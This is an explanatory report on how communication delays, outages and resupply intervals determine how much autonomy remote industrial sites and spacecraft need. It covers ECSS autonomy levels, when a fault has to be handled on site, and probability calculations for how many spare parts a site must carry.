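# How isolation determines the autonomy that remote industrial and space systems need

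## What makes a site isolated, and what makes a system autonomous?

A remote site is a place where outside help arrives late. Examples include offshore oil platforms, Arctic mines, polar research stations, space stations and probes on other planets, though the reasons for the delay and its length vary widely. The people who plan the work and know the equipment best are usually somewhere else. They may hear of a fault too late to deal with it, or hear in time but be unable to send the part needed to fix it. Some decisions therefore fall to the crew, software or mechanical cut-outs on the site, and which decisions these are depends largely on how isolated the site is.

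A site can be isolated in two ways. Communication isolation is the extent to which delay, outages and low data rates prevent people elsewhere from monitoring and controlling a system. Logistic isolation is how long a site must wait for parts, supplies or people. The word "remote" covers both, even though a site can have a lot of one and hardly any of the other.

### Communication isolation

In *Autonomous Systems*, a briefing on NASA's research, Fong (2018) listed delays, bandwidth and communication windows as the constraints that can make control from the ground too slow. They are worth considering separately because fixing one often does nothing to fix the others.

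Delay is the time a signal takes to arrive. The International Space Station (ISS) orbits about 400 kilometres up, and radio waves cross that distance almost instantly, though the equipment that processes and routes the signal can add a few seconds. *Why Moon and Mars?* (Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay between Earth and Mars at 4 to 24 minutes each way, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. A question sent from Mars therefore takes 8 to 48 minutes to get an answer, even if someone on Earth replies at once.

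An outage is a period with no usable link. On 6 April 2026 the four astronauts of Artemis II, the first crew to fly to the Moon since 1972, passed behind it in their Orion capsule, and the Moon blocked the radio path to Earth. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6*, a running log of the flyby, gives the planned blackout as 6:44 to 7:25 p.m. Eastern time, about 40 minutes. Orion made its closest approach to the Moon at 7:00 and reached its greatest distance from Earth, 252,756 miles, at 7:02, both during the blackout. The capsule lost contact completely even though a radio signal covers that distance in only about 1.4 seconds.

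Mars has a longer routine outage during solar conjunction, when the planet passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. Engineers stop sending commands during this period because the Sun can interfere with radio signals, and a garbled command could do real harm. *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's Mars rovers, describes a two-week pause from 11 to 25 November 2023, during which the rovers and orbiters went on collecting limited data. Planners of crewed Mars missions have generally assumed that such gaps are inevitable. Howard and Seibert question that assumption in *Lagrange-Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth-Mars Communications Outages* and examine how relay satellites might avoid the gaps. Relays could in principle remove the outage but not shorten the delay, because no signal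 travels faster than light.

Data rate is the amount of information a link carries per second. A Mars rover's own link to Earth typically manages 0.5 to 32 kilobits per second, while the main relay orbiter can send up to 6 megabits per second, according to *Interplanetary Internet*, an explainer on the space-industry website SpaceNexus. A one-megabyte photograph therefore takes between about four minutes and four and a half hours on the rover's link, and little more than a second from the orbiter. In *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020) give the example of small rotorcraft on other worlds. To plan their flights, operators on Earth need large maps, which are slow to transmit over a weak signal. Operators may therefore have a working link to a vehicle but receive too little data to steer it.

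### Logistic isolation

The wait for a delivery is the time until the next vehicle leaves plus the travel time. The journey to the ISS can take as little as a few hours, so nearly all of the wait is for the next launch. For Mars, both parts of the wait are long. Glaze and colleagues put favourable launch opportunities about 26 months apart and say the journey takes months. A part requested a week too late for one opportunity will arrive more than two years after the request.

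Spare parts also have to be installed once they are delivered. In *Integrated Logistics and Supportability Challenges of Sustained Human Lunar Exploration*, Owens, Cirillo and colleagues studied Artemis Base Camp, a planned NASA outpost on the Moon that would host a crew for about 30 days a year and stand empty for the other 335. A lander could bring spares during the empty months, but under present practice a person has to carry them inside and fit them. Until robots can do that work, repairs will depend on the arrival of people as much as parts.

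A mission's duration is its total length, while its endurance is the time a system must function without resupply. The two are the same for a short trip such as Apollo, because the crew leaves with all its supplies. The ISS has had people aboard continuously since November 2000, but its endurance is only roughly 30 days, the average gap between resupply missions according to Owens and colleagues. By their count, which runs to April 2022, the longest any crewed spacecraft had gone without a delivery was 182 days, on the Chinese station Tiangong. The record beyond low Earth orbit was Apollo 17's twelve and a half days.

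Endurance determines how many spare parts a site must hold. Engineers have learned a good deal from the ISS about keeping machinery running for years, but much less about doing so without deliveries from Earth.

### Seven sites compared

The table below compares delay, outage and resupply. Some of its figures follow from simple geometry. A signal travels about 72,000 kilometres up to a geostationary satellite and back, which takes a quarter of a second, so signal travel time is negligible anywhere on Earth. Sunlight takes 8.3 minutes to reach Earth, and Saturn is between about 8 and 11 times as far from Earth as the Sun is, so a signal takes roughly 65 to 90 minutes to reach Saturn's moon Titan. Titan turns once in about 16 days, so a lander there has no direct line of sight to Earth for about 8 days at a stretch.

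Orion's 40-minute outage applies to a spacecraft flying past the Moon, but a base at the lunar south pole, the region NASA has chosen for Artemis, would lose contact for nearly two weeks at a time without relay satellites, because Earth is below the horizon there for about half of each 27-day orbit. The rows for the platform, the mine and the South Pole give typical conditions, since practice differs between sites.

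| Site | Signal delay | Longest routine outage | Resupply interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | Up to a few seconds, nearly all from equipment | Short gaps between relay satellites | About 30 days | Glaze and colleagues for delay; Owens and colleagues for resupply |
| Offshore platform | Under 1 second | None on a schedule | Hours to days | Delay calculated; otherwise typical conditions |
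| Arctic mine | Under 1 second | None on a schedule | Days by air; about a year for bulk freight that needs open water or an ice road | Delay calculated; otherwise typical conditions |
| South Pole in winter | Under 1 second | Hours a day on some satellite links, none on others | No scheduled delivery until spring | Delay calculated; otherwise typical conditions |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds one way; up to 14 seconds in total with equipment | About 40 minutes for Orion; nearly 2 weeks for a polar base without relays | About a year between crews, as planned | Glaze and colleagues for total delay; NASA for Orion; Owens and colleagues for crews; the rest calculated |
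| Mars | 4 to 24 minutes one way | About 2 weeks | About 2 years | Glaze and colleagues for delay and resupply; JPL for outage |
| Titan | About 70 to 90 minutes one way | About 8 days without a relay | None | Calculated; robotic probes go without resupply |

The two kinds of isolation are distinct, since sorting the rows by radio delay gives a different order from sorting them by cargo access. The South Pole in winter has a radio delay similar to the offshore platform's but is harder to resupply than the ISS. People who winter there can telephone a specialist at home but, apart from rare emergency flights, can receive no deliveries until spring. A radio signal reaches the Moon in just over a second and a spacecraft takes three days, but under the planned crew schedule the wait for the next crew could be up to a year. Conversely, an underwater vehicle may be out of contact with a ship directly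 above it because seawater blocks most radio, yet the ship's crew can winch it aboard the same afternoon.

The kind of isolation determines what a site must have of its own. An engineer on Earth can talk a lunar crew through diagnosing a broken pump with little delay, but the replacement has to be on the Moon already. The underwater vehicle needs no spares, but it must be able to make its own decisions well enough to get through the dive. Mars and Titan have both problems, and on Titan no crew or delivery will ever arrive to correct a wrong decision.

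### What counts as autonomy

NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as a system's ability to "achieve goals while operating independently of external control". Under the taxonomy, a system can include people, so a crew that repairs its own pump without contacting mission control is autonomous in that repair, even if there is no sophisticated software on board. An autonomous system may use artificial intelligence but does not have to.

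Automation, as distinct from autonomy, means that a machine follows instructions prepared in advance to do work that people would otherwise do. Fong's example is the A-Train, a group of Earth-observing satellites that follow one another along the same orbital track. His example of autonomy is the Curiosity rover on Mars, which can use its stereo cameras and onboard path planning to find its own route to a destination that engineers supply. The distinction is less sharp than it first appears, because a path planner is also a set of instructions written in advance. It depends on whether the people in charge have to specify the steps or only the goal.

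Fong breaks the definition of autonomy into two requirements: self-directedness, to achieve goals, and self-sufficiency, to operate independently. These correspond loosely to the two kinds of isolation. A site needs the first when it cannot consult anyone and the second when it cannot receive anything.

A spacecraft may do one job alone and need constant help with another, so it makes more sense to grade the autonomy of each function than of the whole craft. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which space agencies and industry agree on common engineering rules, takes this approach. Its *Space segment operability* (2025) defines four levels for carrying out a mission's normal work, illustrated here with a camera survey of craters. At level E1, people on the ground control the survey in real time, and the craft stores commands only for safety. At E2, they load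 a timetable of commands in advance, and the craft executes each at its set time. At E3, events on board can trigger stored procedures, so a cloud of dust over one crater might start a sequence that skips to the next. At E4, the craft receives goals, such as a list of craters to cover by the end of the month, and makes its own new plan when circumstances change.

A separate scale covers data. At D1 the craft keeps essential records after a failure or a loss of contact with the ground, and at D2 it can store everything the mission produces. A probe could reasonably combine E2 with D2, following a fixed timetable without needing anyone on Earth to be listening. Neither scale covers fault handling. ECSS requires the craft to deal with each failure at the lowest level able to do so and to pass the rest upward, with the ground as the last resort. A simple orbiter may therefore be unable to choose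 what it photographs but still able to switch to a backup computer without a command from the ground.

The E-levels describe what kind of instructions a craft can work from, which is not quite the same as who makes the final decision. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) proposes a scale that separates the two. At its level 3, the onboard software draws up courses of action and submits them to the ground for approval. At level 4, it carries them out and reports afterwards. The software's planning ability may be much the same at both levels, but at level 4 it no longer needs approval to act.

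### Safe mode and the oversight interval

Most spacecraft have a safe mode, a reduced state in which they protect themselves and wait for instructions when they cannot handle a problem on their own. Under the ECSS definition, the craft must also be able to stay in this state unaided for much longer than operators on the ground need to react, and the operators must have permanent communications with it so that they can carry out the recovery. If the craft cannot meet these conditions, it drops into survival mode, where contact may be intermittent and recovery extremely complicated.

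For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that a spacecraft be able to survive in safe mode for at least the length of the longest solar conjunction plus 10 days, which is 24 days for a two-week conjunction at Mars. The standard gives a similar period, 10 days plus any conjunction, as the typical time a spacecraft should be able to continue normal operations without contact. This is harder than surviving in safe mode because normal operations use far more of the spacecraft's systems.

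Waiting can delay a mission by much longer than the wait itself. Amini and colleagues cite the Dawn probe, which relied on nearly continuous thrust from an electric engine. Four days of missed thrust made it reach its first planned orbit around the dwarf planet Ceres 26 days late. Some systems cannot wait at all. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, an opinion piece prompted by Artemis II, gives the example of re-entry, when plasma around the Orion capsule cut off its radio for a second time. A capsule falling through the atmosphere has to keep steering and cannot stop, as a rover in trouble can.

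A machine is left to itself for the length of its oversight interval, the time between two occasions on which people can inspect a system and change what it does. This interval is often far longer than the signal delay. Amini and colleagues mention a proposed Mercury lander that would work through the planet's night with no ground contact for six weeks, although a radio signal takes at most about 12 minutes to reach Mercury. The interval can also be long when the link is perfect. If an offshore platform sends its readings ashore every second but nobody looks at them between midnight and six, its oversight interval that night is six hours. The interval has to be judged against how quickly things on the site can go wrong, since six hours is soon enough to deal with a slow leak but far too late for a fire.

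## When must a decision be made on site?

People or machines on site must make a decision when the time to criticality is shorter than the remote response time. Time to criticality runs from the first sign of a problem until the problem critically affects operations, if no human responds. Remote response time runs from the same first sign until a command from remote people takes effect. For example, if a short circuit will burn through a cable in a second, even an engineer in the next building can't respond in time.

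Spacecraft engineers use this rule in several forms. Amini and colleagues compare how long it takes to command a spacecraft with how quickly the spacecraft or its surroundings can change. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018), a NASA study of an unoccupied ship orbiting Mars, concludes that some events develop faster than Earth can send commands or download the necessary data, so the ship must handle them itself, "either in full or in part". ECSS makes the rule a design requirement. Each mission's designers set a minimum reaction time for people on the ground, in hours, with one figure for ordinary operations and another for critical phases. The spacecraft must handle any fault that needs a faster response.

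### One fault in five situations

The remote response time is a sum of five parts:

*response time = wait for telemetry + one-way delay + human diagnosis + wait for a command window + one-way delay*

Telemetry is the data a machine sends about its own condition, and a command window is a period when people can send it instructions. While the link is open, there is no wait for either.

Suppose a cooling pump begins to fail, and the electronics it cools will overheat in 30 minutes. Engineers on Earth need 15 minutes to find the cause and choose a command. The command takes effect as soon as it arrives. The table shows the same pump in five situations.

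| Situation | Wait for contact | Signal travel, both ways | Diagnosis | Response time | Within 30 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, in contact | None | A few seconds | 15 min | About 15 min | Yes |
| Moon, 40-minute outage just begun | 40 min | A few seconds | 15 min | About 55 min | No |
| Mars, 4-minute delay | None | 8 min | 15 min | 23 min | Yes |
| Mars, 24-minute delay | None | 48 min | 15 min | 63 min | No |
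| Mars, Sun has just blocked the link | About 2 weeks | Under an hour | 15 min | About 2 weeks | No |

The pump and the fault are the same in every row, but in three rows something on the spacecraft has to save the electronics. Whether Earth can respond in time can change within an hour at the Moon and over months at Mars. If the fault appears more than 25 minutes into the lunar outage, less than 15 minutes of the outage remains and Earth can still respond in time. At Mars, with 15 minutes of diagnosis, Earth can help only while the one-way delay is under 7.5 minutes, or when Mars is less than 135 million kilometres away. If both planets' orbits are treated as circles, that is true for roughly five months out of every 26.

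The 24-minute delay is probably a slight overestimate. Glaze and colleagues use it, as does *IP in Deep Space* (2026), a working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. But in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the delay along four possible routes for a crew leaving in 2039. It peaked at 21 to 22 minutes. With a 22-minute delay, the response takes 59 minutes instead of 63, which is still far too slow for the pump.

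The two-week wait in the last row depends heavily on the radio frequency, because the Sun interferes more with lower frequencies. As a rough guide, McBrayer and colleagues treat S-band, the lowest of the three bands they compare, as unreliable when Mars appears within 4° of the Sun in the sky. The limit is 2.3° for X-band and 1° for Ka-band, the highest. Over the eight conjunctions from 2034 to 2049, Mars spends an average of 19.6 days within 3° of the Sun, 11.8 days within 2° and 2.9 days within 1°. In three of the eight, it never comes within 1°, so a Ka-band link might stay open throughout.

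A relay satellite could also send signals around the Sun. McBrayer and colleagues considered placing one on Earth's orbital path, well ahead of or behind the planet, and found that the detour would add about five minutes each way. With the relay, a response about the pump would take about 69 minutes when the delay is longest, instead of two weeks. The electronics would still overheat before advice arrived, but the crew or software could wait for advice from Earth on a fault that takes half a day to become serious.

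### Why diagnosis takes longer at a distance

The 15 minutes for diagnosis is the least certain part of the total. It is enough only if the engineers can find the cause from the first batch of data. If they need another reading, requesting and receiving it adds another round trip. At Mars's shortest delay, this raises the response time from 23 minutes to 31, and the command arrives a minute too late. At the longest delay, the response time rises from 63 minutes to 111.

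Teams in a laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier took significantly longer to repair system failures when their messages were delayed, according to a summary Karasinski (2025) presented to a NASA research workshop. Most of the difference occurred when they communicated by voice. However, the data suggested that teams without a delay were more prone to incorrect repairs.

Few studies have tested the relevant delays, so it is hard to say how much longer diagnosis would take on a real mission. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024), a review of experiments on people working together over a delay, found 22 suitable papers containing 32 sets of results. Only one set involved a delay in the range expected for the Moon, and it came from air traffic controllers talking to the pilots of uncrewed aircraft. Four papers studied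 problem-solving under Mars-like conditions, all with a one-way delay of five minutes rather than the 22 minutes at which the crew would most need to work alone.

Even short delays matter for some decisions. Parisi and colleagues expect a round-trip delay of 4 to 14 seconds on the Artemis missions to the Moon, compared with about 3 seconds on Apollo. With a 14-second delay, flight controllers on Earth may still have plenty of time to diagnose a pump that has half an hour left. But controllers currently also watch astronauts carry out procedures and correct them as they go. In 14 seconds, an astronaut can open the wrong valve and move on to the next step, so a correction from Earth may arrive too late.

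ECSS also requires designers to consider the longest time the ground stations or control centre might be unexpectedly unavailable, as well as the expected gaps in coverage. A failed antenna in Spain adds to the response time just as the Moon does when it blocks the signal.

### Acting without Earth

When commands from Earth would arrive too late, a spacecraft may still be able to follow a plan that people wrote earlier. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) includes a mission operations example with a round-trip delay of 14 minutes. With that delay, the landing would be over before a response to its start could reach the spacecraft. But engineers know beforehand in what order the parachute and engines have to work, so they can store much of the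 sequence on board.

A stored plan works only as far as people can predict what will happen. Amini and colleagues give the example of Deep Impact, a NASA mission that deliberately crashed a small craft into Comet Tempel 1. The comet was about 7 kilometres across, and the craft approached it at 10 kilometres per second. Astronomers could not determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit from Earth in advance, so the craft had to steer itself using its own navigation software. Both the landing and the comet impact were too fast for remote control, but the impact required much more judgement on board.

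Onboard software can be too slow as well. ECSS does not allow a fault-protection system to react to a single reading, because one stray value could shut down healthy equipment. If the software checks a sensor every ten seconds and waits for three bad readings in a row, it reacts at least 20 seconds after the first bad reading. That is fast enough for the cooling pump but not for a short circuit, which needs a fuse or something equally quick.

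The rule covers only the decisions that remote people cannot make in time. When a system could safely wait, whether it may act alone depends on how much authority people choose to give it.

### An empty ship in Mars orbit

Badger and colleagues applied the rule to an entire spacecraft. In their scenario, a crew spends about 500 days at Mars and leaves its ship in orbit while working on the surface. The ship must be in good order for the journey home. Mars blocks its contact with Earth for about one hour of each two-hour orbit, and at some point the Sun blocks contact for two to three weeks. NASA calls an unoccupied ship like this dormant, but most of its systems keep running as usual. The main exception is life support, which isn't needed while the ship is empty.

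The study uses four quantities, which it calls autonomy drivers, to measure how much each system depends on people. Mean time between commands is how long a system typically runs before people have to give it a foreseeable instruction, including confirmation of something it did automatically. Mean time between interferences is how long it typically runs before something unforeseen requires people to intervene, such as when its surroundings do not match the engineers' model and they have to change the software. Mean time between telemetry is how long ground controllers can go without data and still monitor the system properly. The last driver is time to criticality.

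A system may need to make decisions on site even when its signals reach Earth quickly and it can wait safely for help. Amini and colleagues mention Intrepid, a proposed lunar rover that would have to cover 1,800 kilometres in four years. Its signals would take little more than a second to reach Earth, and it could safely stop at almost any point. But stopping too often would put it behind schedule, so people could intervene no more than once every 6 to 16 kilometres.

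From the conditions at Mars, Badger and colleagues derived three requirements:

1. The ship must be able to operate without ground control for two to three weeks at a stretch, to cover the solar conjunction.
2. Each system must be able to go more than an hour between telemetry transmissions, to cover the time behind Mars.
3. Each system must have a time to criticality of several hours or more.

The requirement is only several hours, even though the ship may lose contact with Earth for three weeks, because the crew on the Martian surface would have the same commands and telemetry as mission control and could step in during an emergency. A fault therefore has to remain manageable only for the longest gap in contact between crew and ship. If nobody were on the surface, faults would have to remain manageable for weeks, or the ship would have to fix them itself.

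The ship's orbit also affects how long the crew is out of contact. McBrayer and colleagues studied a more recent NASA plan in which the ship takes five Martian days to complete each orbit. A crew at a landing site at 35° north would be out of direct contact with the ship for an average of 16 hours and 46 minutes at a time. Without relay satellites, the figure of "several hours" would have to be raised to at least 17.

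The next table gives the study's estimates for avionics (the ship's computers and control electronics) and life support. The value before each arrow is practice as of 2018, mostly on the International Space Station, and the value after it is what the Mars ship would need.

| Task | Time between commands | Time between interferences | Time between telemetry | Time to criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
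| Avionics: keep current state | Weeks → weeks | Months → months | Minutes → weeks | Minutes → months |
| Avionics: change state | Minutes → minutes | Months → months | Seconds → days | Minutes → months |
| Avionics: respond to immediate faults | Weeks → a month or more | Minutes → months | Seconds → weeks | Seconds → months |
| Life support: condition the air | Minutes → days to months | Days → weeks to months | Minutes → weeks to months | Minutes to months → hours to months |
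| Life support: manage pressure | Minutes → weeks to months | Days to weeks → weeks to months | Seconds to minutes → weeks to months | Minutes to hours → hours |
| Life support: manage water | Hours → weeks to months | Days → weeks to months | Minutes → months | Minutes (leak) to weeks (quality) → hours (leak) to months (quality) |

In normal operation, the station's avionics already go weeks without a command, which is as long as the Mars ship needs, but people on the ground monitor them almost continuously. When a unit fails, controllers download its logs and switch it off and on again. If that does not work, they ask an astronaut to replace it. An empty ship behind the Sun has no astronaut aboard and cannot reach the controllers, so the largest gap in the avionics rows is in responding to faults.

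The target for changing the state of the avionics would still involve commands every few minutes, even though a question and answer between Earth and Mars take at least eight minutes. According to the study, most of these changes would happen while Earth can check the result, or would run from a sequence stored on board, which Earth could send in a single transmission.

Life support has less demanding targets for time to criticality. An empty cabin can be colder or damper than an occupied one, as long as no water freezes or condenses on the equipment. Even within a single system, faults can vary greatly in urgency. At present, a leak in the water system may damage other equipment within minutes, so the ship would have to detect and isolate it, whereas contaminated water can wait until the crew returns and needs drinking water.

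These values are rough, because they rest partly on specialists' judgement of what is feasible and because "months" covers a wide range. They are more useful for finding where a spacecraft depends most on people than for specifying its software. The study's conclusions also mistakenly recommend reducing time to criticality, when the rest of the document is about increasing it.

### Why data rate matters separately

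A warning that the pump is failing takes almost no time to send, but the logs that explain why may take much longer. Suppose the engineers need 10 megabytes of them. At 32 kilobits per second, the top speed of a Mars rover's direct link to Earth, the download takes about 42 minutes. With Mars at its closest, this raises the response time from 23 minutes to 65, slightly longer than with a fast link and Mars at its furthest.

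The same calculation shows how much data the engineers have time to request. At the shortest Mars delay, they have seven minutes to spare, in which the rover's link can carry about 1.7 megabytes at its fastest and 26 kilobytes at its slowest. They might get a few temperature readings but not a detailed recording of the pump's vibration.

Delay and data rate often get worse together, because signals weaken with distance. De Curtò and colleagues calculated that a Mars link would fail near solar conjunction at 64 kilobits per second but would work at 4. Sending 10 megabytes of logs would then take over five and a half hours instead of 21 minutes. They conclude that the spacecraft must be ready to lower the rate without authorisation from Earth. That is sensible for an unexpected loss of signal, but engineers know the dates of conjunctions years ahead and can schedule the change.

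Analysing more data on board reduces the amount to send. The space station transmits all its sensor data to the ground, where people and computers do nearly all the analysis. Badger and colleagues suggest that a Mars ship's power system could record detailed snapshots of significant events and send the most important first. This would save time, but the software would make a decision that people now make. If it ranked the wrong snapshot first, engineers on Earth might spend their 15 minutes diagnosing the wrong fault.

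### Making faults develop more slowly

Designers can also reduce the need for autonomy by lengthening the time to criticality. If the electronics in the pump example could tolerate 70 minutes without cooling instead of 30, people on Earth could respond in time at any Mars delay, provided that the link was open and the first batch of data was enough. A larger block of metal to absorb the heat might achieve this without new software, but it would add some weight.

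Badger and colleagues recommend looking for such changes early in the design. A fire on the space station currently requires a response within seconds, and their target for an empty ship is hours. The station already relies on its design and materials to control the hazard, with alarms as an addition. Leaving out toxic substances would go further, because the ship would not need a system to detect and remove them. Batteries can keep equipment running after a solar panel fault, and for longer if the power system switches off nonessential equipment.

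Backup equipment also gives operators on Earth more time to respond. Under the study's proposed requirements, a critical system should switch to a backup after its first failure and keep working. It should then stay on the backup until operators can intervene, and act further on its own only if they cannot do so in time. The requirements limit autonomy in this way because unnecessary functions make a spacecraft more complicated and require more testing.

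This is also how safe mode works. For the pump, the onboard system could simply switch off the electronics before they overheat. People on Earth could then take days to find the cause and decide what to do, so only a small part of the response has to happen on site.

Slowing faults down has limits. Stretching the pump's 30 minutes to 70 may be easy, but covering a solar conjunction would mean stretching them to two weeks. Connections between systems can also shorten the time available. Badger and colleagues describe how a failure in an electronics unit could produce a false sensor signal, which might set off an emergency response elsewhere in the ship. The original failure may have been harmless for months, but the response could cause trouble within seconds. Poor sensing also leaves less time, because time to criticality is counted from the first sign of a problem. If the pump has been wearing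 out for a week but the only sensor measures the temperature of the electronics, most of the useful warning time has already gone.

### The Autonomy Necessity Score

De Curtò and colleagues, whose paper also tests language models as onboard decision-makers, propose a single number for comparing how much autonomy different missions need. They apply this Autonomy Necessity Score to seven designs from student projects at a Spanish university, ranging from satellites in low Earth orbit to buoys floating on a sea on Titan. The formula is:

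*score = log₁₀(τ + 1) / 5, up to a maximum of 1*

Here τ is the round-trip signal delay in seconds. Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in delay adds about 0.2. A delay of one second, used for the Earth satellites, gives 0.06. The 840 seconds used for Mars gives 0.585, and the 9,521 seconds used for Titan gives 0.796. The score would reach 1 at a delay of about 28 hours, far longer than a signal's round trip to any planet in the solar system.

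The paper describes the score as derived from the ratio of the delay to the timescale of critical events. That would closely match the response-time rule, but the formula contains only the delay. As a result, the score ranks two situations in the pump example in the wrong order. Mars at a four-minute delay scores 0.54, although Earth can save the electronics there. A spacecraft at the Moon scores 0.11 even at the start of a 40-minute outage, when Earth cannot save them.

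The same thing happens among the paper's own missions. The Mars landing and a group of Mars navigation satellites both score 0.585, even though the landing is over in seven minutes and a satellite in a stable orbit can often wait for instructions. One of the Earth missions tracks very fast aircraft and updates its estimate of their position 20 times a second. With a one-second delay, its ratio of delay to event time is 20, compared with 2 for the Mars landing, yet its score is about a tenth of the landing's. The paper charts delay against event time and marks where the delay is too long for remote control, but the score leaves out this comparison.

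A better measure would be the remote response time divided by the time to criticality. If this ratio is above 1, the decision has to be made on site. For the pump, the ratio is 0.5 on the Moon during contact and 1.8 at the start of the outage. At Mars, it ranges from 0.8 for the shortest delay to 2.1 for the longest. Engineers would need a separate ratio for each kind of fault, so they would lose the convenience of one number per mission.

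The paper labels 840 seconds as the worst-case delay for Mars, but McBrayer and colleagues found a delay of 22 minutes each way, which gives a round trip of 2,640 seconds and a score of 0.68. A landing can take place when Mars is closer, but navigation satellites that stay for years will operate across the full range of delays. The paper's discussion also places the Mars landing among missions that score above 0.74, which contradicts its table.

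The least plausible input is the round-trip delay of 0.1 seconds for a group of five underwater mine-clearing vehicles, whose score of 0.008 is the lowest of the seven. The paper also describes an acoustic link with a range of 3 kilometres. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so a signal would take four seconds to cover that distance and return. A delay of 0.1 seconds would fit a distance of about 75 metres, which might be realistic between neighbouring vehicles but not over the full link. With a four-second delay, the score rises to 0.14 and the vehicles move from last place to above both groups of Earth satellites. Even the higher score is a poor measure of how much they need to decide for themselves. The paper acknowledges that their main difficulty is working among mines without satellite navigation, and a mine can explode long before a message has travelled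 3 kilometres.

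## How does the resupply interval determine what a site must carry?

A site has to carry enough supplies to last until its next delivery, however many years it stays in use. Planners can easily work out how much water and food and how many scheduled replacement filters it needs, because the crew uses them at a known rate. Spare parts are harder to plan for because nobody knows which parts will fail, so the stock has to cover more failures than average.

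This is why the number of spares a site must carry depends more on endurance than on duration. If a delivery is due in a month, the site only needs enough spares to cover more failures than expected in that month, because the delivery can replace whatever it used. If the next delivery is three years away, the site must start with enough to cover more failures than expected over all three years.

### Calculating the number of spares

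Planners express the risk of running out as a probability of sufficiency, the probability that the spares carried cover all failures before the next resupply. Owens and de Weck, in *Limitations of Reliability for Long-Endurance Human Spaceflight*, give the formula for a part that fails at random but at a constant average rate. Written out term by term, it is:

*POS = e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)ⁿ/n!]*

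POS is the probability of sufficiency, *t* is the endurance and *n* is the number of spares. The failure rate, λ, is the average number of failures per day, so λt is the expected number of failures before the next delivery. The constant *e* is about 2.718, and *n*! means all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* multiplied together. The terms in the brackets, each multiplied by e^(−λt), are the probabilities of zero, one, two and so on up to *n* failures, according to the Poisson distribution.

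Engineers usually quote the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is 1 divided by λ. A part with an MTBF of 1,000 days has only a 37% chance of still working after 1,000 days, though the figure is easily mistaken for a lifetime.

Suppose a pump has that MTBF, and planners want a probability of sufficiency of at least 0.999, meaning no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of running out. The table gives the result for three endurances. Ninety days is roughly the resupply interval that Owens and de Weck use for the International Space Station (ISS), although the more recent average is about 30 days. A mine that receives its heavy freight once a year must last 365 days. NASA planners wanted a habitat that could support a crew for 1,100 days on a trip to Mars and back.

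| Spare pumps | 90 days | 365 days | 1,100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9139 | 0.6942 | 0.3329 |
| 1 | 0.9962 | 0.9476 | 0.6990 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.9938 | 0.9004 |
| 3 | Target already met | 0.9994 | 0.9743 |
| 4 | Target already met | Target already met | 0.9946 |
| 5 | Target already met | Target already met | 0.9990 |

The pump needs two spares for 90 days, three for 365 and five for 1,100. A site that runs the pump for 1,100 days will need 1.1 replacements on average, however often it restocks. If it restocks every 90 days, it never has to hold more than two spares, but if it gets no deliveries, it has to start with five. The site with deliveries could run out in any of twelve intervals, so its chance of running out at some point is about 1 in 700, but it would then wait at most 90 days for another pump.

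The number of spares rises more slowly than the endurance, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over a longer period. The Mars trip is twelve times as long as the 90-day interval but needs only two and a half times as many spare pumps.

### When every kind of part has to last

A crew depends on many parts besides the pump. If running out of any one of them would disable the system, the overall probability of sufficiency is the product of the probabilities for each part. *Supportability Concepts for Crewed Deep Space Exploration* (Piontek, Owens and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car crossing the Sahara with five kinds of replaceable part. If each has a probability of 0.99, the overall probability is only about 0.95, which means about a 1 in 20 risk of running out of at least one part.

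With 100 kinds of part, all as reliable as the pump, carrying five spares of each would give a probability of about 0.91 of not running out of any part during the 1,100-day trip. To get the overall probability back to 0.999, each part would need a probability of about 0.99999, which takes eight spares instead of five. The number of spares per part rises from two to three for 90 days, and from three to five for 365 days.

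Planners can save weight by treating parts differently. Owens and de Weck use a program that searches for the lightest set of spares that meets the overall target. Extra fuses add almost no weight, so the crew can carry plenty and accept a slightly higher risk of running out of spares for a heavy pump.

Designers can also reduce the number of spares by using the same part in several places. Suppose a ship has two pumps of different designs, each with an MTBF of 1,000 days. For a 0.999 probability of having enough spares for both pumps over 1,100 days, the ship needs six of each design, or twelve in total. If the two pumps are identical, eight spares are enough, because any of them can replace either pump.

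Mistakes in diagnosis also raise the number of spares needed, because a crew or program that replaces a healthy part uses up a spare that can't be replenished until the next delivery. In their later work, Owens and de Weck multiply the expected number of failures by a "K-factor", which allows for problems such as crew errors and false alarms. If these raised the number of pump replacements by half, the Mars trip would need seven spares instead of five.

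### Why better parts are not enough

More reliable parts would need fewer spares, but it is very hard to make a part reliable enough to need none. Owens and de Weck calculated the mean time between failures (MTBF) needed to keep the risk of running out of spares below 1 in 1,000. The last column of the table below shows how much more reliable the part must become for the crew to carry one fewer spare.

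| Spares carried | MTBF as a multiple of endurance | MTBF for a 1,100-day mission | Improvement needed to carry one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 4.2 years | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 2.3 | 6.9 years | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 5.2 | 16 years | 4.2 times |
| 1 | 22 | 66 years | 45 times |
| 0 | About 1,000 | Over 3,000 years | – |

Reliability programmes have raised the mean time between failures by a factor of 2.1 to 6.7, according to US military figures cited by Owens and de Weck. Eliminating the need for spares would take a 45-fold improvement. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it leaves out manufacturing defects and other faults that could affect every copy of a part.

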